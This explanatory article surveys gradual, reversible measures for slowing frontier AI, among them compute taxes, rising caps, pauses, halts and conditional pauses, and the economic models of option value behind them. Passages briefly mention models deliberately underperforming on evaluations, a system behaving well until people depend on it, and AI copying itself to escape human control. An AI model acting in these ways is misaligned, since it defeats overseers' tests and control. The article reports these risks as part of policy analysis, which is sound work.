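# Gradual, reversible measures for slowing advanced AI development

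## What is a gradual, reversible measure for slowing AI?

A gradual, reversible measure for slowing artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule, price or commitment that slows the improvement of the most capable AI systems and that a government or company can later loosen or withdraw. Two examples would be a tax on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and a limit on that computing power that rises every year, but more slowly than companies would like. These measures target frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Supporters want the extra time for research on keeping such systems under control, for defences against misuse, and for workers and institutions to adjust.

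A slowdown measure, as used here, lets AI development continue. A pause stops a defined activity, such as training models above a set size, for a limited time. A halt stops frontier development until stated conditions are met, with no fixed end date.

### How the idea developed

For years, many of the people most worried about advanced AI barely discussed slowing it down, which Katja Grace (2022) argued was a mistake in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She counted three things as slowing: reducing the speed of progress in general, moving people and money from riskier work to other work, and halting categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. She had no strong view on whether anyone should do any of them, though her first guess was "probably". She objected that researchers who were willing to try designing a safe superhuman machine dismissed restraint as too ambitious.

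Grace spends much of the essay arguing that restraint in developing technology is common. She lists valuable technologies that, she guesses, have moved far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, among them nuclear energy, human cloning and some vaccines. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that societies do slow technologies down, but they are weaker evidence about whether doing so was wise, and the vaccine ban could equally be read as a warning against it.

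Grace also guesses, without much confidence, that people tend to treat every force as all or nothing, so they dismiss a regulation as worthless if it misses one dangerous project and don't count a delay as a delay unless it can last forever. This habit would lead them to dismiss gradual measures, which can only have limited effects.

The usual objection to slowing AI is that somebody else will race ahead. Grace answers with a toy game in which two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10, and if the world survives, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player. Building alone is then worth −1 − 5 + 5 = −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 each player gets if both abstain. Against an opponent who builds, however, a player loses 10 on average by abstaining and only 6 by building. Each player therefore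 does best by copying the other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would build regardless. With these payoffs, building alone becomes worthwhile if the chance of disaster falls below 45%. But Grace invented the payoffs, and notes that it is unrealistic to treat extinction as ten times as bad as paying for the research. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, finds a similar structure and adds the difficulty that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary will race ahead whatever the others do.

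In March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also proposed new regulators, tracking of computing power and liability for harm. By 2026 the discussion had shifted to "pacing", meaning deliberate control over how fast frontier AI advances. But thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that July wanted the tools for a later slowdown and did not yet want a change of speed. Such tools are attractive for their option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Carlsmith calls developing them "building the brakes".

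### Intensity, duration and reversibility

Measures for slowing AI differ in intensity (how much they lower the rate of progress), duration (how long they stay in place) and reversibility (whether, and how easily, someone can loosen or withdraw them). A gradual, reversible measure has low intensity, long duration and high reversibility, but many proposals have only some of these properties.

The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have been reversible, since it had a time limit, but it would not have been gradual, because the training runs it covered would have stopped at once. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a scenario in which development slows gradually but the slowdown is hard to reverse. Anger at many separate harms produces an anti-AI coalition, the coalition wins regulation, government support for the industry declines, and development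 slows. This could happen without any single rule stopping development, but undoing it would probably mean repealing many laws, each with its own supporters and purpose.

A long slowdown can also be severe. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes spreading as much progress as 2025 saw over five to ten years. That would cut the pace by 80 to 90%, making the proposal much closer to a pause than its title suggests.

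Intensity and duration trade off against each other. Ignoring catch-up and feedback, a 10% cut in the rate of progress for five years loses half a year of progress, the same as a six-month full stop. The two measures differ in when the loss occurs and how many chances there are to change course along the way. One commenter on the LessWrong post calls a slowdown and a pause "functionally similar", except that a pause is simpler to enforce. Another would accept only a staircase, in which progress stops until scientists understand the strongest existing systems, then advances one step and stops again. A staircase and a ramp can look the same when averaged over ten years, so a definition of "gradual" needs to specify the time scale.

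A measure's intensity also changes over time if no one adjusts it. The Substack writer felipecalerof notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that companies will pay more for computing power as AI becomes more valuable, so a tax at a constant rate slows AI less each year. A fixed cap instead becomes more restrictive as demand grows past it.

A legislature can repeal a restriction in a day, but repeal does not return the world to where it would have been without the restriction. Chips and algorithms keep improving while the restriction is in force, and this unused progress, known as an overhang, allows a fast catch-up once it ends.

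### A scale from disclosure to halt

felipecalerof describes pausing and slowing as a "continuum of braking intensity". The mild end of the table below comes from that essay and the pause from the 2023 letter. The halt comes from a later Future of Life Institute letter on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, had more than 50,000 signatories.

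| Measure | Example | Effect on the rate of progress | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Companies must test their models and report the results, along with how they divide their computing power (felipecalerof) | Little direct effect; gives regulators the evidence for setting anything stronger | Repeal |
| Tax | A charge on research computing power that climbs as a company uses more (felipecalerof) | Makes each further step dearer; companies choose how far to slow | A lower rate |
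| Rising cap | A limit on computing power for training that grows more slowly than companies would choose (felipecalerof) | Puts a ceiling on growth | A faster rise, or removal |
| Pause | Six months without training above GPT-4's level (Future of Life Institute) | Zero for the activity covered | A date |
| Halt | A prohibition on developing superintelligence (Center for AI Safety) | Zero for the work covered | Stated conditions |

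If regulators revise a rising cap in each period as evidence comes in, it becomes an adaptive speed limit.

How strictly a measure is set can matter more than its type. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a proposal that frontier companies must devote a minimum share of their computing power to serving outside customers. A 70% minimum would slow development, while a 100% minimum would pause it by leaving no computing power for building better models. A steep enough tax would work as a ban, and felipecalerof makes a similar point about licences with very strict safety conditions. The table also ranks measures only by intensity, not reversibility. Disclosure is the mildest measure in it, but making a trade secret public can't be undone.

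### What makes AI advance

Developers build a model by training it, which means adjusting its internal parameters on large amounts of data. This takes compute, the field's word for computing power, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Better algorithms reach the same capability with less of it. The two multiply, and the product is called effective compute:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

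Suppose, for illustration, that compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. A rule that froze compute would still leave threefold growth, at least until the shortage of compute began to slow the search for better algorithms.

Revenue from AI products attracts investment, investment funds research, and research yields products that earn more, so anything that reduces revenue also slows progress in capabilities a little. *Slowing AI* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists compute, money, ideas, data, research talent and AI research tools as inputs that an intervention could restrict. The tools create AI R&D feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If this feedback became strong enough to drive rapid progress through software alone, it would cause a "software intelligence explosion", which felipecalerof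 treats as one of three possible grounds for slowing AI development, alongside mass unemployment and evidence of catastrophic risk.

The effect of a measure depends heavily on which compute it restricts. R&D compute is what a developer uses for experiments, data generation and training, as opposed to serving customers. felipecalerof puts final training runs at only about 10% of it, though the figure rests mainly on an estimate for one lab in one year. If the figure is roughly right, a cap on the size of training runs would leave most algorithmic research unrestricted. It would still hinder some research, because some ideas work only in large models. For example, felipecalerof doubts that the "reasoning" methods of recent systems would have worked at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

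Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Most people encounter it when they use a deployed product, but companies also run models internally to generate training data or write research code, which is part of development. A rule that exempts all inference would therefore exempt some development work. The AI Futures Project sees another loophole, in which an outside firm buys inference, uses it to produce training data and sends the data back to the developer.

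### Four meanings of "slowing AI"

People who agree that AI should slow down may want different things. The simplest is for some level of capability to arrive later. The AI Futures Project defines pacing this way, as moderating when AIs above a specified level appear in a given jurisdiction. Its plan for international action would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

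A second aim is more time in the critical window, the range of capabilities just short of the dangerous ones, where preparation does the most good. Researchers can then experiment on systems close to those they fear and use capable AI to help. felipecalerof argues that a six-month pause well before the window would delay it without lengthening it, and may shorten it if the overhang from the pause is still speeding up progress when the window opens. A small slowdown also adds little time. If the window would last one year at full speed, a 10% slowdown extends it by about six weeks, and doubling it requires halving the rate of progress. A longer window isn't automatically better, because it also gives thieves more time to steal models and rivals more time to catch up.

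Slowing AI's spread through the economy is a separate goal that concerns deployment more than development. The Carnegie Endowment's (2026) survey of forecasts about AI and work treats the speed of capabilities and the pace of diffusion as distinct unknowns. *Too Fast to Adjust*, by the economist Levy Yeyati (2026), gives a reason to care about the pace of diffusion: faster adoption can do more harm even if the final level of automation is the same. In its model, displaced workers enter a retraining system with finite capacity. Faster adoption displaces the same number of workers over a shorter period, which exceeds that capacity and leads some to leave the labour force permanently. This result is theoretical, and its importance depends on how rigid retraining is in practice.

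A tax on deployment could serve that goal while barely affecting the frontier. If the tax on commercial services is too high, though, customers will switch to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can copy and run them. This is an example of leakage, the movement of restricted activity to places, firms or methods that the restriction does not cover. The AI Futures Project's minimum for outside customers would have roughly the opposite effect to a deployment tax. It would slow the frontier and, by shifting more compute to serving customers, probably speed up AI's spread through workplaces.

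Finally, slowing AI can mean shrinking the front-runner's lead, though this is more often a side effect than a purpose. felipecalerof points out that a cap on each company's R&D compute constrains only the leaders and lets followers close the gap. This is a loss for anyone counting on a cautious leader, because a leader can use its lead to do safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". With more companies at the frontier, more of them also have to agree before anyone can slow down later. Others would welcome a narrower gap because they fear concentrated power, and the 2040 plan is meant to spread power across more companies and countries.

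Slowing AI development in one country could either narrow or widen its lead over others. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If American companies used a slower period to secure their systems against theft, they might reach the most dangerous capabilities with a larger lead than they would have at full speed.

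## Why slow AI gradually instead of pausing it?

The main argument for slowing AI gradually, made by felipecalerof, is that a lasting slowdown can add time within the critical window, while a short, early pause only delays the window. How strongly this favours a gradual slowdown depends on how well anyone can tell where the danger begins.

### The critical-window argument

Each risk can have its own critical window, and some may have more than one. For misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, the window may open when researchers can build contained examples of the problem and test remedies on them. For unemployment, it may open when AI has just begun to displace workers, since governments will then find it easier to win support for measures such as a basic income.

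Nobody knows where these windows are, and people may not recognise one even while they are in it. A government that pauses too early stops progress when preparation achieves little. It also stops learning where the window is, because that evidence comes from more capable systems.

Suppose that at full speed AI would enter the window in three years and leave it in four. With a six-month pause after the first year, it would enter at 3.5 years and leave at 4.5, so it would still spend 12 months inside. If progress instead ran at 80% of full speed from the end of the first year, AI would also enter at 3.5 years but leave at 4.75, spending 15 months inside.

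This example favors the slowdown, since the slowdown delays progress by nine months in total and the pause by only six. Only three of the slowdown's nine months fall inside the window. If a nine-month pause had started inside the window, all nine months of delay would have fallen there, so someone who knew when the window would occur would choose the pause.

Uncertainty alone doesn't reverse that result. Suppose the window is equally likely to be any one of the next four years' worth of progress. Running through all four at 80% speed costs a year and adds three months to the window, wherever it is. Pausing for a year somewhere in the four costs the same and has a one-in-four chance of adding 12 months, which is also three months on average. The slowdown is then better if the first few months of preparation do the most good, and felipecalerof does expect returns to diminish. The pause is better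 if preparation needs most of a year and anything less is useless. (These sums leave out overhang, which makes an early pause look worse.)

The deciding reason to slow AI gradually is that a slowdown can be adjusted. If signs of danger appear, a government with a slowdown already in force can tighten it, even to a full stop. felipecalerof thinks the best policy may be to slow down on the way into the window, pause there for a while, and then let capabilities rise slowly. The pause would have to end eventually because once researchers have learned most of what they can from systems at one level, they need stronger systems to learn more. Since the window has no sharp edge and preparation becomes more useful gradually, the strength of the measure should change gradually too.

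### Adjusting, starting early and learning

A government can adjust a cap that proves too strict or too loose, whereas it can only keep or lift a pause. But Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill from 2024 that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best systems available at the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, lawmakers would have had to pass another to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to an agency, which can update them faster but is less accountable to voters.

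felipecalerof suggests two ways around slow decision-making: thresholds that tighten the measure automatically, or a schedule that tightens and loosens it by default unless officials intervene. Both require someone to choose the thresholds or the schedule in advance, which takes some of the knowledge that adjustable measures were supposed to do without. A government also can't undo both kinds of error equally well. If a cap was too strict, raising it lets development resume. If it was too loose, lowering it does nothing about the models that companies have already trained.

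Supporters also argue that a weak measure is easier than a severe one to adopt now and strengthen later. There is some evidence that weak measures are easier to adopt. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, while Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance that the United States or Europe will soon adopt a moratorium on data centres or a treaty against frontier development. But these laws mainly require disclosure, and their passage is little evidence of whether legislatures would later tighten a tax or a cap. felipecalerof also gives an argument for waiting: a government with the power to slow AI may use it even when another tool would work better.

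Finally, continued progress gives researchers evidence and better tools. Carlsmith emphasizes automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work of making their successors safe, because human researchers in the field are scarce and slow. Pausing now would limit these researchers to the AI assistants they already have.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants a halt, considers it an irresponsible gamble to keep developing AI in the hope that it will help with safety research. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that the first AI systems able to do this research may not solve the safety problem quickly, and that more capable ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good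 reason to believe that the systems shared their goals, or that systems with different goals could still be made to do useful work. Continuing therefore makes sense only if AI becomes very useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous, and if the gap between those points is large enough for development to stop within it.

### When a pause works better

felipecalerof gives four conditions under which a pause could still be the right choice. Harm might jump suddenly as capabilities rise, so that creeping towards the edge protects people much less than stopping short of it. Preparation might be nearly as useful far from the danger as close to it, which would remove the reason to wait. There might be no early indicators of where the dangerous capabilities lie. Or preparation might need more time than any slowdown could provide.

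At least one of these conditions may well hold for misalignment, the risk that most worries supporters of a halt. For this risk, felipecalerof prefers hard caps to taxes because misalignment "either causes catastrophe or not", so the harm jumps rather than rising gradually. He still prefers a slowdown to a halt, partly because limiting how fast capabilities grow would give tests a chance to catch dangerous ones as they emerge. If companies test their models at fixed intervals, slower progress means a smaller jump in capability between tests, though this helps only if the tests work.

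A conditional pause relies even more heavily on tests. Governments or companies agree in advance on a set of dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Development stops when a model shows enough of these abilities, and resumes only when its developer can show that the risk is under control. Winter and Bullock favour this general kind of rule, called an if-then commitment, which takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs.

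A conditional pause has advantages over one with a fixed starting date. It comes later, so researchers have stronger models to study, and the evidence that triggered it may persuade people to keep it in place longer. It also doesn't require companies to give up anything they are already doing, which should reduce opposition. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research notes that models may deliberately underperform on evaluations, and that capabilities may improve faster than anyone can write new tests. A test run after training also can't prevent the training of a dangerous model, only its further development and use. Governments would also have to agree on the trigger before they need it, and international agreements often take years to negotiate.

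### The case for a halt

Scher and colleagues at MIRI start from much the same uncertainty as felipecalerof but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that because nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous capabilities, governments should set limits low enough to be confident of stopping in time. They don't expect developers to solve misalignment before superintelligence arrives, and they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable.

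Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, which was already public at the time, took about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. People could still use existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

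The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would otherwise make the limit on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the treaty's limit. A gradual cap on training runs would have the same problem, which helps explain why felipecalerof would limit all R&D compute instead.

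Scher and colleagues also give reasons for acting before the danger is visible. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people run it as well as what they train next, which requires more invasive monitoring. While governments wait, chips spread and become harder to track, and governments may build secret facilities. MIRI adds that there may be no "warning shot", meaning a disaster bad enough to alert the world but not to end it.

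The halt might have to last for decades, because Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the necessary research could take that long. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can continue if five years isn't enough. Their possible conditions for lifting it include several years of demonstrated success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean losing some of AI's benefits, ending the American lead and creating powers that governments could abuse.

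The best gradualist reply is that if a halt will probably break down after a few years, starting it early uses up those years when they do the least good. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is close to MIRI's estimate that it falls threefold each year. If the leading developers stopped while algorithms kept improving at that rate, a rogue project with 10% of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less compute for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed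 progress up again.

MIRI's answer is the ban on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Carlsmith thinks a government could enforce such a ban fairly well within its own borders. It is much harder to be highly confident that a rival country has no secret project, and he finds the surveillance this would require frightening in itself.

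Supporters of a halt raise an equally serious objection, that a slowdown still leads to the dangerous threshold, only later. If nobody can detect the threshold, an industry moving at 80% of full speed will still cross it unknowingly. Researchers may use the extra time to develop better tests or safer methods, but if they don't, the slowdown has only postponed the danger. A gradual policy therefore needs some rule for when to stop completely, and anyone who thinks such a rule would always take effect too late has good reason to prefer a halt.

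Barnett and Scher compare a halt, their preferred path, with three alternatives: an American national project racing to build superintelligence, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and light regulation as high-risk for loss of control and misuse. These ratings are their own judgements, and none covers a scenario in which governments slow development by an adjustable amount, so the comparison gives little help in choosing between a slowdown and a halt.

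### Building the brakes

MIRI's proposals aim for a halt but approach it gradually. Barnett and Scher accept that the political will for a halt doesn't exist. They mainly ask for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments could build it without agreeing on how large the risk is or committing to use it. The treaty proposal likewise includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions as support grows.

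Carlsmith also wants people to have the means to stop, but he expects them to use it differently. He argues for restraint because making AI safe takes time, and if developers don't have enough time at some stage, humanity could permanently lose control. In his view, opponents who admit this could happen but reject restraint in all circumstances are planning to die in those cases. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would hold back superintelligence for several years. He also warns against assuming that today's politics will last, since attitudes could change quickly once AI begins to transform people's lives.

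He envisions developers having to meet a safety standard before each new stage, with regulators revising the standards as they learn more. If unapproved projects were catching up, for instance, it might make sense to let a careful developer proceed on weaker evidence than before. This resembles a conditional pause that renews at every level of capability, rather than a single pause during which researchers solve the problem before the race resumes.

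Carlsmith thinks this could work within one country much like the regulation of aircraft or nuclear power. A company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that its next system is safe enough, and could not legally proceed until a neutral body approved the case. Companies could still compete and keep their secrets from one another.

The same arrangement is harder to run between rival countries, because inspectors may need to see a developer's most valuable algorithms to judge its safety case. The United States would expect some inspectors to pass what they saw to China. Any leak could also help secret projects and shorten the time that restraint lasts. A complete stop avoids the problem because developers would not be seeking approval for new systems. A steadily rising cap on compute might also avoid much of it, because inspectors could monitor chips without judging whether each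 new system was safe. The problem is greatest for the most responsive kind of restraint, in which permission depends on closely inspecting each system.

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, particularly if countries merged their AI work into one project or if one country enforced the rules through military dominance. He also thinks democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. These dangers might sometimes outweigh the benefits of restraint, even while a serious risk of misalignment remains. He doesn't think people concerned about safety should abandon technical research to campaign only for a ban, because the research could matter whether or not a ban succeeds.

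### Preparing without slowing

Winter and Bullock would build government capacity now and leave the pace of AI development alone. They think that AI could cause a transition as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, but that nobody knows which benefits and risks it would bring. Governments would eventually have to regulate such a technology, and recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. Governments should therefore start on both now and avoid heavy regulation until it is clear what is needed.

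The essay is "radical" mainly in the spending it proposes. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to devote almost unlimited money and effort to preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving such a transition would justify the cost many times over. But they want to avoid any significant harm to innovation.

Their proposals include confidential reports to government, public disclosure, independent audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. They describe one abandoned American reporting rule as requiring about five companies to email the government every few months. Audits would cost companies more, though in their view still not much.

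They oppose a moratorium on its merits as well as on political grounds. Restricting development in democracies might not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because research would continue in authoritarian states, and powerful AI might itself prevent a war or a pandemic. They also point to nuclear energy, where they think overregulation kept dirtier power sources in use, probably causing hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they accept that strong regulation could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing.

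The weakness of this plan is that governments can lose options while they prepare. A government could learn from reports and audits that it needs to slow AI development, but not where the world's AI chips are or whether another country has stopped. MIRI's off switch would require both, and Scher and colleagues expect the task to become harder as chips spread. A weak tax or cap would also give officials practice measuring compute and catching evasion, which they wouldn't get from reading reports.

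Winter and Bullock's strongest answer is that an early cap might target the wrong thing and then be hard to remove, as regulation often is. A badly designed reporting rule would do less harm. Still, any adjustable slowdown would need most of the institutions they want to build, since a government can't tax research compute without knowing how much each company uses.

### If AI spreads slowly anyway

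Society may have time to adapt even if no one slows AI down. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects spread slowly because companies had to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. In a slide deck on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters worse if AI behaves like a normal technology.

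Slow adoption is a reason to worry less about jobs, but a much weaker reason to worry less about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They argue instead that restricting access to AI would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments that want more time would have to keep expanding their control over models and research. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could then undo the restrictions, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on them instead of strengthening its defences.

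Kapoor and Narayanan prefer measures that build resilience to restrictions on releasing models. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix security flaws. These steps would help against threats from any source. But resilience depends on many institutions acting together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has a poor record of this. They also concede that short-term limits on access can give defenders time to prepare, which is close to the case for a mild slowdown. Because they mainly criticize restrictions on release, some of their criticism would not apply to a measure that slows development without keeping models from the public.

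The AI Futures Project disagrees with them about how fast AI itself will progress. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, producing systems so capable that estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter. If that's right, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection, because AI could speed up its own development inside a few companies before their customers see the results.

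That reply relies mainly on the project's own forecasts, whose range of dates is wide enough to support very different policies. If the loop is ten years away, governments have time to build defences, try a mild slowdown and adjust it several times. With only two years, few could pass a tax on research compute before the loop began, and those that did might not have time to revise it.

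## When is the time gained worth the benefits delayed?

Even when slowing AI works, it delays the benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what happens during it. A delay can be very valuable if people discover a serious harm before anyone has committed to it, or if researchers gain time to prevent one. If nobody learns or prepares anything in the meantime, the benefits arrive later and nothing is gained.

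### The value of waiting to learn

Economists worked out the logic of waiting in the 1970s while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards, when better information about its value would arrive later. A planner who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving will develop too readily, because preserving also lets the planner change course once the information arrives. Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result and called it the "irreversibility effect". This extra benefit of preserving, the option value of waiting, exists only if the choice is hard to reverse and the information arrives in time to affect it.

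Suppose a company can deploy a new AI system throughout the economy, and nobody can undo the deployment. Deployment is worth 10 if the system is safe and −50 if it is harmful. Waiting one period reveals which it is, but reduces the benefit of a safe system to 9. With a 5% chance of harm, deploying now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 on average. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, because the company would not deploy a harmful system and so would lose nothing. If the chance of harm is p, deploying now is worth 10 − 60p and waiting is worth 9 − 9p, so waiting is worth more whenever p is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

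At 5%, deploying now has a clearly positive average payoff but is still the wrong choice. It would be the right choice if the company could withdraw a harmful system after losing only 5, because deploying now would then be worth 9.25. It would also be the right choice if waiting revealed nothing and the company deployed anyway. Waiting would then be worth 6.05 instead of 8.55, so the information gained by waiting is worth 2.5.

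Some harms may appear only when people use a system. In that case, the company can deploy a tenth of the system first and the rest one period later if the first part proves safe. A safe system then yields a benefit of 1 immediately and 8.1 later, while a harmful one causes a loss of 5.

| Policy | Payoff if safe | Payoff if harmful | Average at a 5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully now | 10 | −50 | 7 |
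| Wait and learn the answer | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 9 | −50 | 6.05 |
| Deploy a tenth, learn the answer, then decide | 9.1 | −5 | about 8.4 |

Proceeding gradually is nearly as good as waiting when waiting alone would produce an answer, and much better when it never would. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

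The gradual path is only better than full deployment if a small deployment does a small amount of harm. If deploying a tenth of the system could cause the full loss of 50, the gradual path would be worth about 6.1, less than deploying everything at once. This may be the case for misalignment, where a single system that escapes human control could be enough to cause a catastrophe. With these numbers, the trial must also catch a harmful system at least 38% of the time for the gradual path to beat full deployment. A system that behaves well until people depend on it could pass the trial.

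### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some can't switch back. A disaster seems less likely the longer the economy goes without one. A sector should switch once the gain from using the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it.

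The best path is gradual adoption, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and typically accelerating as confidence in the technology's safety grows. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

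If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption takes longer because the technology's potential damage grows along with its power. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. With the example's numbers, the paper's formula implies that the faster-improving technology should begin spreading after about 9 years instead of 18, but finish later. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt faster.

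Faster progress can also favour waiting even when no disaster is possible. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company choosing whether to wait, run a pilot or deploy AI fully. If the company expects much better AI soon, committing to today's version becomes less attractive, especially if parts of the system would be hard to swap later. But a company that learns a lot from real use may still do best by deploying now.

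In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this if regulators knew the damage in each sector. A uniform tax rate would delay adoption without changing the order of adoption across sectors, which is a problem if some of the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the highest-risk sectors until a disaster seems sufficiently unlikely.

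Acemoglu and Lensman's figure of 40 to 60 years shouldn't be read as a forecast for AI. In their example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody should adopt it for the first several years. The example also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that some early experimentation may be worthwhile if people learn from using it. Their model covers adoption, but some of the worst dangers of frontier AI could arise inside a developer before any other company adopts its system.

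### An adjustable speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both by doing, because scaling up a technology shows what it does, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. In each period, a single developer chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the gain or the loss.

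The developer's interests differ from society's because it might bear less of the harm or receive a disproportionate share of the gains. In the earlier example, if the chance of harm is 25%, society would lose 5 on average from immediate deployment, but a developer that receives the full benefit and bears only half of the harm would gain 1.25. The developer may also know more than the regulator, and the regulator can't tell how much more.

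Koh and Sanguanmoo compare an adaptive speed limit with a fixed ceiling, a tax, and payments that depend on everything the developer has done so far. Under the adaptive limit, the regulator caps the technology's scale in each period and moves the cap as evidence arrives. The developer pays nothing for staying under the cap and cannot exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

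Their Theorem 1 shows that no policy gives society a better guaranteed result than the cap when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how far its interests diverge from society's. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the best the regulator can do is choose the scale directly, which the cap achieves. If the developer knows more, it can use that knowledge only to go slower than the cap allows. The developer is more willing to take risks than society is, so any news that makes it hold back should make society want restraint too. The developer's private knowledge can therefore help society but not hurt it.

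Theorem 2 shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives this guarantee and never leaves the regulator with a clearly better alternative later. Other policies with the same guarantee impose the same cap but can reward the developer for scaling up to it. The regulator would later want to remove that reward, because a developer that wants to stop early may have good reason to. Whether the regulator will stick to the policy matters because companies that expect a policy to change will plan around the change.

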